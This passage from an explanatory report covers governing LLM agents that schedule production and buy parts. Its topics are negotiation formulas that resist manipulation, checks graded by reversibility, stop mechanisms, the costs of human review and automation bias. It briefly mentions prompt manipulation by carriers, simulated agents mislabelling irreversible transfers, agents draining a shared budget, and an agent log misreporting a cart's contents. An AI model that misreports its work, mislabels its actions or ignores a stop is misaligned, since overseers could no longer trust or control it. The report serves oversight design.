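This design protects strongly against manipulation because the formula does not take the carrier's messages as input. A carrier cannot raise the formula's offer through persuasion or by putting instructions in a message. The language model could still write the wrong price or promise an extra payment, so the software should check each message against the formula's output before sending it. The carrier's price also has to be extracted from its reply, and a misread figure would lead to a wrong decision.

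Nguyen and colleagues ran 115,125 negotiations over invented loads. In one part of the test, they compared the formula with a language model that set its own prices:

| Result | Formula | Model sets prices |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Deals with carriers that barely moved from their first price | 4.4% | 32.9% |
| Deals with carriers that made one large concession and then very small ones | 24.4% | 60.9% |
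| Savings in completed deals, as a share of the price range | 0.690 | 0.642 |
| Times the broker lowered an offer, per negotiation | 0 | 2.64 |

The difference in the overall deal rate could be due to chance. The formula's lead in savings is also less impressive than it looks, because it covers only completed deals and the formula failed to reach many of the difficult ones. If a failed negotiation counts as zero savings, the two are practically equal:

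formula: 64.4% × 0.690 = 0.444

model: 69.6% × 0.642 = 0.447

The model was fairly small, and its prompt did not tell it to avoid lowering its offers, so a stronger model with better instructions might beat the formula. The formula did not get better prices than simpler rules. A broker that raised its offer in equal steps saved just as much and closed slightly more deals, though it sometimes lowered an offer when the target changed. The main reasons to use the formula are therefore that it is predictable and hard to manipulate.

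In a further test, language models played the carriers while the broker sent template messages, so the test does not show whether a model would write the broker's messages reliably.

A company that keeps the model away from numbers loses some deals with tough negotiators, and it loses flexibility because this formula handles only price. If the seal supplier offers 120 seals now for $11 each and 80 in two weeks for $9, a language model could check the offer against the pump schedule, but the formula can't account for a split delivery. As one compromise, the company could let the model choose among packages of terms that ordinary software has already priced.

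With a fixed formula, carriers may also learn to wait. The broker's savings were 0.666 with carriers that held out until close to the deadline and 0.813 with cooperative carriers.

### How strict each check should be

The right level of checking depends on how much money the company would lose after trying to undo an error. Suppose the agent orders 1,000 housings made to the factory's own design, at $40 each. There is a 1% chance that the order is wrong, and a review would catch half of such errors:

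value of a review = chance of error × share caught × remaining loss

The percentages in this example are invented, but they show how quickly the value of a check grows.

| Stage when someone notices the error | How to undo it | Remaining loss | Value of an earlier review | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft or unsent order | Delete it | $0 | $0 | A log |
| Sent but not accepted | Withdraw it, if there is time | $0 | $0 | Caps, duplicate and supplier checks before sending |
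| Accepted order | Cancel for a 15% fee | $6,000 | $30 | The same checks, plus approval above a set value |
| Started batch | Resell for 20% of the price | $32,000 | $160 | Approval and a fresh check of quantity and design |

A review that costs $30 in planner time barely pays for itself when the supplier allows cancellation, but it is clearly worthwhile when work starts immediately. The company should therefore classify an order by the stage it will have reached by the time someone could notice an error. If the supplier's software accepts orders within seconds, sending an order is as serious as having it accepted. The buyer's software can hold each order for an hour before sending it to allow time to catch errors.

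Schedule changes become harder to undo as the production date approaches. A planner can easily move a job in week 20 back and forth, but not one whose parts the warehouse has already set out. The frozen window, which restricts changes close to production, is a rough way of making checks stricter as the date approaches.

The agent should not decide how reversible its own action is. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, trusted software classifies each action by its tool and message type, and puts unknown actions in the strictest class. When simulated agents falsely labelled final transfers as refundable, exposure exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. With correct labels, sorting by reversibility let through 1.8 times as much value as a cap that counted every transaction in full, so sorting can make strict limits interfere less with routine work.

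### Stopping an agent halfway

If someone stops the scheduling agent after it has moved the pump run to week 11 and the compressor job forward to week 9, but before it has arranged earlier delivery of the castings, week 9 will contain a job without parts. The software can prevent this by grouping related changes and entering either all of them or none. It can't hold back emails and purchase orders that have already gone out, so it should keep a list of them for someone to cancel or complete.

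An instruction to stop works only if the agent follows it. A reliable stop removes the agent's write access in the planning software and the mail system. It also has to cover messages waiting to go out and any other agents that act on this agent's output.

Once the agent is stopped, the factory needs a fallback plan for what to build the next morning. This could be the last schedule a planner approved, updated every night for finished jobs, together with a fixed reorder threshold for each part. If planners write the plan only after the stop, they have to work from records that the agent may have filled with errors. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate advise operators to set thresholds for switching back to systems without AI, and to be able to return to conventional automation or manual work. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to work without it, so a factory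 should practise using its fallback plan.

Stopping the agent can itself cause harm. Seals take four weeks to arrive, so if nobody orders them this week, a line may halt next month. When the agent restarts, it may send suppliers several days' orders at once, and such bunching contributes to the bullwhip effect. Returning to an older schedule also moves many jobs a second time.

The simulated purchasing agents had a milder version of this problem. Once the buying rush used up the shared budget, routine orders had to wait until the budget was renewed. In another test, a misbehaving group of agents used so much of the budget that a well-behaved group completed only 48% of its normal work. Capping the misbehaving group's share raised this to 89%. A company should therefore stop as little as possible, for example by blocking large orders and new suppliers while a fixed rule continues to reorder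 ordinary parts.

Foley & Lardner advises manufacturers to require a manual override in the vendor's contract and to settle who pays for losses if the override is unavailable. These terms would matter most for an agent that runs on the vendor's servers.

### Trial runs before write access

Before giving an agent write access, a company can run it alongside its planners. The agent receives live data and records what it would do, while the planners make the real decisions. The company can then count the proposals that would break a hard limit and review the ones that differ from the planners' choices. A difference may be a planner's mistake rather than the agent's.

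A trial in which the agent's decisions are not carried out cannot show how its errors build up. If the agent would have ordered 20 seals too many on Monday, Tuesday's stock records do not include them, so the agent starts again from the planner's correct decision. The trial also cannot show how suppliers would respond to the agent's messages, because those messages are never sent. The company needs simulations in which the agent's actions affect later weeks. It should run each situation many times and examine the worst results, because averages in the Beer Game hid very expensive runs.

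The number of test orders limits what a company can conclude about an agent's error rate. If none of n independent test orders contains a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Thirty clean results are compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%, and 300 with a rate of up to about 1%. For an agent that places 200 orders a week, a 1% rate would mean an average of two serious errors weekly. Even a good test result therefore does not justify removing the hard limits.

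Besanson suggests starting with a trial in which the agent takes no real actions, then giving it part of the real work, and finally all of it. CISA and its partners similarly recommend starting on test equipment and moving to more realistic systems before production. The company should repeat the tests after each change of model or prompt.

### The boundary with machine control

In their guidance of 3 December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies also recommend that the plant's network send data out to AI systems without giving them permanent access to the plant. The scheduling agent can then use a copy of the machine data but has no login for the machines' controllers, so an attacker who takes over the agent does not gain a direct route to the machines.

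In a highly automated plant, releasing a production order may load the machine settings directly. The execution software should accept only a job number, a quantity and the name of a set of settings that engineers have approved, and reject any order that specifies a speed or temperature itself. It can also prevent a press from starting after its inspection date has passed, using the date in the maintenance records rather than one supplied by the agent. These rules apply the idea of separation to scheduling, but the agencies do not prescribe them in this form.

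If AI changes control logic, the guidance calls for additional points where a person can intervene, triggered, for example, by safety thresholds or readings from other sensors. It also notes that AI may respond too slowly for some control tasks. Logs should record the AI under its own identity so engineers can tell whether an agent or a supervisor released a job.

The guidance is voluntary and written for operators of critical infrastructure, so a pump factory has no duty to follow it. It is also based on the agencies' judgment rather than test results. But for an agent that only plans production, the separation is little burden, because planning does not require access to the controllers.

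A schedule can be dangerous even when every machine runs within its approved settings, for instance if it puts the same crew on ten night shifts in a row. Machine controls cannot prevent that, so the planning software needs its own limit on working hours.

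## Human approval and responsibility inside the company

Hard limits can block an order that is too large or goes to the wrong company, but they cannot catch a normal-looking date that an agent entered after misreading a supplier's email. Companies mostly rely on people to notice such errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, of which 74% depend mainly on human evaluation.

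### How reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it properly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. For example, a planner could approve a delivery date that the agent misread, or fail to notice that the agent did not place an order.

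People can miss errors even when the evidence is on the screen. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve employees of a large technology firm to run a web-browsing agent on three tasks at once. Excluding runs that hit a time limit or a technical fault, the final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve price comparisons for aquarium tickets. In the failed pizza order, the agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed the log although the cart held only two.

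The researchers then built a display that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The samples are small, but *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 36 people who did programming tasks with an agent. They were often very confident while missing hidden defects, partly because they ran only generic checks. A planner who checks a schedule for double-booked machines would likewise miss a job that comes from a duplicate order.

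The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra work. An approval screen should therefore make rejecting a change as easy as accepting it.

Experience seems to make people less likely to follow wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched from their own answer to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US Military Academy. Training may explain the gap, although the groups differ in other ways. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not; all four had experts do a task from their own field.

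Planners may even be too critical. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a retailer switching to an AI forecasting system. Users lowered forecasts that were too high and raised those that were too low, and they reacted more strongly to poor forecasts when these came from AI. However, planners soon learn from sales figures whether a forecast was wrong, whereas they may approve a purchase order and never learn that the agent misread an email, so they have less reason to become suspicious.

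Overruling the software can also do harm. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes a field experiment in which store managers kept postponing orders the software recommended and rushed to place others it had not recommended.

None of these experiments had planners approve hundreds of changes made by an agent each day, so any estimate of the share of errors planners would catch is a guess.

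### The cost of reviewing 400 changes a day

Suppose an agent at the pump factory proposes 400 changes a day, of which 1% are wrong. A review takes three minutes and catches 70% of errors. Reviewing everything takes 20 hours, the full working day of two and a half planners:

400 × 3 minutes = 20 hours

4 errors × 30% missed = 1.2 errors left

If planners review only the largest 5% of changes, they need one hour a day to check 20 changes. If errors are spread evenly across all changes, those 20 contain 0.2 errors on average, and the planners catch an average of 0.14 errors. About 3.9 errors a day remain.

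Both methods find 0.14 errors per hour of work. Choosing the largest changes therefore finds errors no more efficiently, and is worthwhile only if errors in large changes do more damage. Suppose such an error costs $20,000 and any other error costs $200:

| Changes reviewed | Planner time | Errors left per day | Expected damage per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | $4,760 |
| Largest 20 | 1 hour | 3.9 | $1,960 |
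| All 400 | 20 hours | 1.2 | $1,428 |

The first hour saves $2,800. The other 19 hours together save $532, or $28 an hour, which is probably less than the planners cost.

A change's size is only a rough guide to the damage it can do, because moving a small job within the frozen window can stop a line. The factory should review the changes with the highest expected loss, which is the chance of an error multiplied by its cost. If software could select 20 changes that contained half of the day's errors, one hour of review would catch 1.4 errors, ten times as many as if the errors were spread evenly.

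*Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses similar reasoning for a financial summary with nine figures. If checking each figure takes three minutes and a missed error costs ten hours, checking all of them pays only when the error rate exceeds 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. In the factory, a three-minute review at a 1% error rate pays if an error costs more than about seven hours of work:

3 minutes ÷ (1% × 70%) = 429 minutes

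The 70% may be optimistic, because people tend to miss things that are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them. Using the majority answer of seven students appeared to make this worse, because most individual answers on those images were already wrong. If planners missed as many, a full review would leave two errors a day instead of 1.2. Only 1% of changes in the factory are wrong, so planners could miss an even larger share, although reading cell images is a very different task.

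In a field experiment, the same researchers mixed in images with known answers and gave feedback on them. Raising the share of cancerous cells in these images from 20% to 50% shifted people's mistakes from misses towards false alarms. A factory could put known errors into its planners' queue in the same way, as long as approving one doesn't change the real schedule.

Planners can also reject correct changes by mistake. If they do this with 1% of the 396 correct changes each day, they block about four good changes while catching 2.8 bad ones. Full review could then do more harm than good, for instance if the good changes are urgent orders and the bad ones are easy to reverse.

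### Four ways to oversee an agent

Having a person approve each action suits decisions that are few and hard to undo. The approver should see the supplier's original email next to the proposed change, so that the agent's summary is not the only evidence. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on a machine's recommendation if they decided before seeing it. A planner could read the email and write down the new delivery date before seeing the agent's. This takes longer, so it is practical only for a few important changes.

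With approval by exception, most actions go ahead automatically and software holds the rest for a person to approve. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests holding actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. A misread date would still get through if it fell within the normal range.

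The amount of work this saves depends on how well the software picks out doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For 400 changes a day, this means 157 or 118 reviews, a difference of about two hours that a company would miss if it compared agents only by accuracy.

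Supervision by sampling means that a person checks a random selection of the agent's changes after it has made them. If planners check 20 of the 400 changes made each day, they find an error about once every seven working days, so sampling prevents little damage directly. It is better at detecting a sudden decline in the agent's performance. If a software update raises the error rate to 10%, planners will find more than one error a day in their sample. But the agent will already be making 40 errors a day, so sampling alone is suitable only for changes that are cheap to reverse.

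A second agent can check all 400 changes at little cost, but it may share the first one's blind spots, as the supervising agent in Project Vend did. It may also check too much or too little. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer that had the error rate and the price of a check checked more as errors became more common, but did not follow the cost calculation. The company should therefore decide how much the second agent checks. It should also let that agent hold a change but never release one that needs a person's approval.

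People still need to check a sample of the changes that the second agent passes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates reviews of American food-aid payments, shows that even an AI that flags every error of the kinds it can detect misses all other kinds. Ordinary review can still find errors in the cases the AI doesn't flag.

The table matches these methods to five decisions, according to how often each occurs and how hard it is to undo.

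| Decision | Main form of oversight | Who checks, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Resequencing jobs outside the frozen window | Approval by exception, plus a random sample | A planner, if a promised delivery date moves or much capacity is lost |
| Changing the frozen window | Approval of each action | The planner and the shift supervisor, before the change |
| Reordering a standard part | Sampling, within hard limits | A buyer, every week |
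| Admitting a new supplier | Approval of each action; a second agent checks the documents | The purchasing manager, with finance confirming the bank details |
| Altering contract terms | Approval of each action; a second agent compares the wording | The manager responsible for the contract, with a lawyer for warranty or liability |

No experiment has tested this allocation in a factory. Research on human oversight in manufacturing is at an early stage. Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim combine existing approaches into one structure in *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing*, but state that it is not a validated framework.

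### Who answers for the agent

An agent's orders usually bind the company, so the company has to decide in advance who is responsible for them internally. Each agent needs a named owner who decides what it may do, monitors its error rate and can switch it off. For a scheduling agent, the head of production planning is a better choice than the IT department, because a planner can recognise a bad schedule.

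People who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly, according to *Computer Says No* (2021), but they need time to do so. Horváth's *Human-on-the-Hook* describes planners who may have to review hundreds of AI recommendations a day and accept them because checking takes more effort. A planner who had to approve 400 changes in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each. If the planner misses an error, the owner who set the workload should be accountable for it.

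Many companies have a delegated-authority table, which lists what each employee may sign. A buyer might be limited to $5,000 and the purchasing manager to $50,000. An agent should have its own row in the table, enforced by hard limits. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. The row needs more than a spending limit, and Zhang recommends that the software also encode approved suppliers, substitution rules and the conditions for escalating a decision. In her example of substituted electronic parts, a substitution rule could have required equal warranty terms.

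Companies also commonly separate ordering from payment approval, so that an error or fraud has to get past two people. This protection disappears if one agent does both. Deloitte proposes a procurement agent that handles routine purchases from order to payment with the help of other agents. Separate logins would not restore the protection if these agents all accept the same forged delivery note. Ordinary software should match the invoice with the order and the warehouse's own receipt, and someone in finance should deal with any mismatch.

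To investigate an error, the company needs to know what information the agent had and who allowed the action. Zhang wants decision logs to be repeatable, but running a language model again may produce a different answer. The log therefore has to preserve the original decision. For the late seals, it should contain:

- the supplier's email, and the stock figures and schedule at that moment
- the version of the model and its instructions
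- the authority limits in force
- every change and message, with the name of the approver and the time

The agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence because IMDA warns that it may not faithfully explain what the agent did. The log should also record changes that people make. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes undocumented interventions as a known problem when planners adjust forecasts by hand.

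Alerts must reach someone who can act on them. If the agent empties the next morning's schedule at 2 a.m., the night supervisor needs permission to restore the fallback plan. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when no approver is available. This is sensible for a new supplier, but routine orders should instead follow the fallback plan's fixed reorder rule.

Every order should include the phone number of a person who can confirm, correct or cancel it, so that a supplier puzzled by an order for 10,000 housings can ask about it before it starts making them.

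### Three proposals applied to the late seals

Deloitte's published proposal for governing agents sends only novel or high-risk cases to a person. A late delivery is not novel, so the agent might well respond to the two-week delay of the seals for week 9 by resequencing production without approval, even though week 9 is frozen. Deloitte gives no thresholds for "high-risk" and no test results, but it does leave the choice of new suppliers to people.

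The Institute for Supply Management, an American professional body, published Zhang's five priorities for redesigning supply chains, but the views are her own. She asks companies to define the agent's authority, the limits of delegation, which law governs each contract and how payments are handled, and to keep records that can settle disputes. These rules would establish whether the agent could buy seals from the more expensive supplier, and on what terms, but they would not help anyone notice that the agent had misread the delivery date when placing an authorised order.

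Singapore's framework does more to test whether human approval works. The government launched it on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and a revised version followed in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework recommends tracking how quickly people respond to approval requests and how often they overrule the agent, since a low override rate may mean that they approve everything.

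The override rate is hard to interpret when errors are rare. In the example with 400 changes, a perfect reviewer would reject only 1% of them, and so would a careless reviewer who rejected four at random. The company could tell the two apart by adding known errors to the queue and checking how many each reviewer catches.

The framework also cites sending communications as an example of an irreversible action that may need approval. If the pump factory applied this literally, a person would have to approve every reminder to a supplier, yet IMDA itself says that continuous oversight of all agent work becomes impractical at scale.

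One of the framework's case studies comes from Dayos, which sells AI automation and uses an agent for its own IT requests. The agent handles 60% of requests alone, subject to an audit every two weeks. It needs an engineer's approval for 30% and is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%. With the same proportions, people at the pump factory would spend six hours a day on 120 approvals and make another 40 changes themselves. Dayos reports no error rates, and an IT change such as a password reset is easier to undo than most purchases.

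### The dispute over full autonomy

Supporters of greater autonomy see human approval as a bottleneck. Deloitte argues that agents can watch for disruptions around the clock and manage millions of parts, while people work in shifts and pass decisions to one another.

Delay can indeed cost more than an error. Suppose a second supplier offers to hold 200 seals at $12 each for one hour on a Friday evening, and losing them would stop a line at a cost of $10,000. If 1% of such orders are wrong and the goods are then worthless, a review saves at most $24:

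1% × 200 × $12 = $24

Waiting until Monday for approval would be a bad decision.

Human judgment also offers less protection than many rules assume. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), people often reject good algorithmic advice and follow bad advice. This weakens the case for requiring human approval of every agent action but does not support full autonomy. If people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors, a company should not use their approval to justify giving the agent a dangerous task.

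Opponents doubt that agents understand enough of the situation. Koev, who works for the planning software company Transmetrics, argues in *Employing Augmented Intelligence in Modern Supply Chains* that an experienced planner would recognise a fragile supplier relationship that an agent might miss, and that important data often sits in inboxes and spreadsheets. He wants agents to propose actions and people to decide. He also warns that planners who distrust the system override it and add buffers until the system resembles the old spreadsheet.

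*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that neither testing nor reviewing results reliably catches agents' errors, so people must supervise the work as it happens. This would be reasonable for a long contract negotiation, but no factory could do it for 400 small changes a day.

A company can avoid some of these delays by approving actions in advance. The purchasing manager could authorise the agent to buy up to 200 seals at $12 each from one vetted supplier if the main delivery is late. The agent could then accept the Friday offer immediately, but would still need approval for a higher price or an unknown supplier.

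Employees can lose planning skills even if they approve the agent's schedules in advance. IMDA warns that agents may take over the simple tasks on which new employees learn. Approval would then become less reliable, because a person who has never built a schedule is less likely to recognise a bad one. Planners could keep in practice by scheduling one production line themselves each week without seeing the agent's plan. Comparing the two plans afterwards would also show the company where the agent goes wrong.
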